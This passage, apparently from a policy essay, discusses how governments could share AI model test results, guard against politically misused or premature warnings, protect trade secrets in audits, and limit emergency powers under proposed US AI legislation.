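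The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty sends data from its worldwide network of stations to all member states and leaves each government to judge whether an explosion was a nuclear test. Testing institutes in several countries could likewise run the same test on the same model and share the scores. Governments would then not have to trust one another's conclusions, and the states that support the Finland-Norway call would have a way of knowing when to meet. For unreleased models, however, the developer's country would have to give foreign testers access, and the American export controls of June 2026 seem to have shut out even British testers.

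### Political misuse, leaks and acting too early

Governments can misuse warnings. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, called Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without listening for them, but suggested that one might already be in use. Opponents of arms control used the report effectively, though many of its claims proved exaggerated. A government could similarly exaggerate China's progress in AI to justify a race, or decide that a company it disliked had crossed a threshold.

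Fixed thresholds make it harder for a government to use a warning unfairly, because it has to show that a particular test gave a particular result. It would also help to send each warning to legislators from more than one party and to let a court review the evidence afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises "strong government oversight and due process", but the bill's final text will have to specify what companies can appeal. Governments can also act unfairly without a warning system, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk without needing a test.

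The second objection is that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, as the policy director of the industry group NetChoice says in the Washington Examiner. More people would know the secrets, but a warning need not contain them. Evaluators who work on the company's computers do not need to take copies of the model away. It is also a crime for US federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Some risk of theft or bribery would remain, so only a few people should see the underlying evidence.

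The third objection is that governments will act too early and burden a useful industry with bad rules. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, agree that this is a real danger, but they think governments that wait for certainty may act too late. They recommend that governments prepare to regulate before deciding whether to. This means hiring experts, collecting information from companies, protecting whistleblowers, building the capacity to test models, sharing information with allies and writing definitions that officials can update quickly.

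Their argument assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that nobody knows how best to govern it, that it will eventually need some regulation, and that capable institutions take a long time to build. They also assume that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone would want to restrict it now, and someone who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy would see little reason to spend money on these institutions. The argument is persuasive for people between these positions, because a good testing office is useful to both optimists and pessimists, and if AI progress stalls, the government will mostly have lost salaries and computing time.

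Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds would be worth its cost. The cost-loss rule does justify many precautions when the possible loss is very large, but some could make things worse, and governments cannot pay for all of them. Not all the measures they favour would be nearly costless for companies, since a mandatory test before each release could delay products, especially if the testing office had too few staff.

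Legal powers also differ from other preparations because a government may use them before it understands the problem, as the Commerce Department seems to have done with its export controls in June 2026. The SAFE AI Act could recreate this situation for a time. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Congress could reduce the risk by funding evaluators first, or by requiring the secretary to get an independent technical opinion within a few days of each emergency order.
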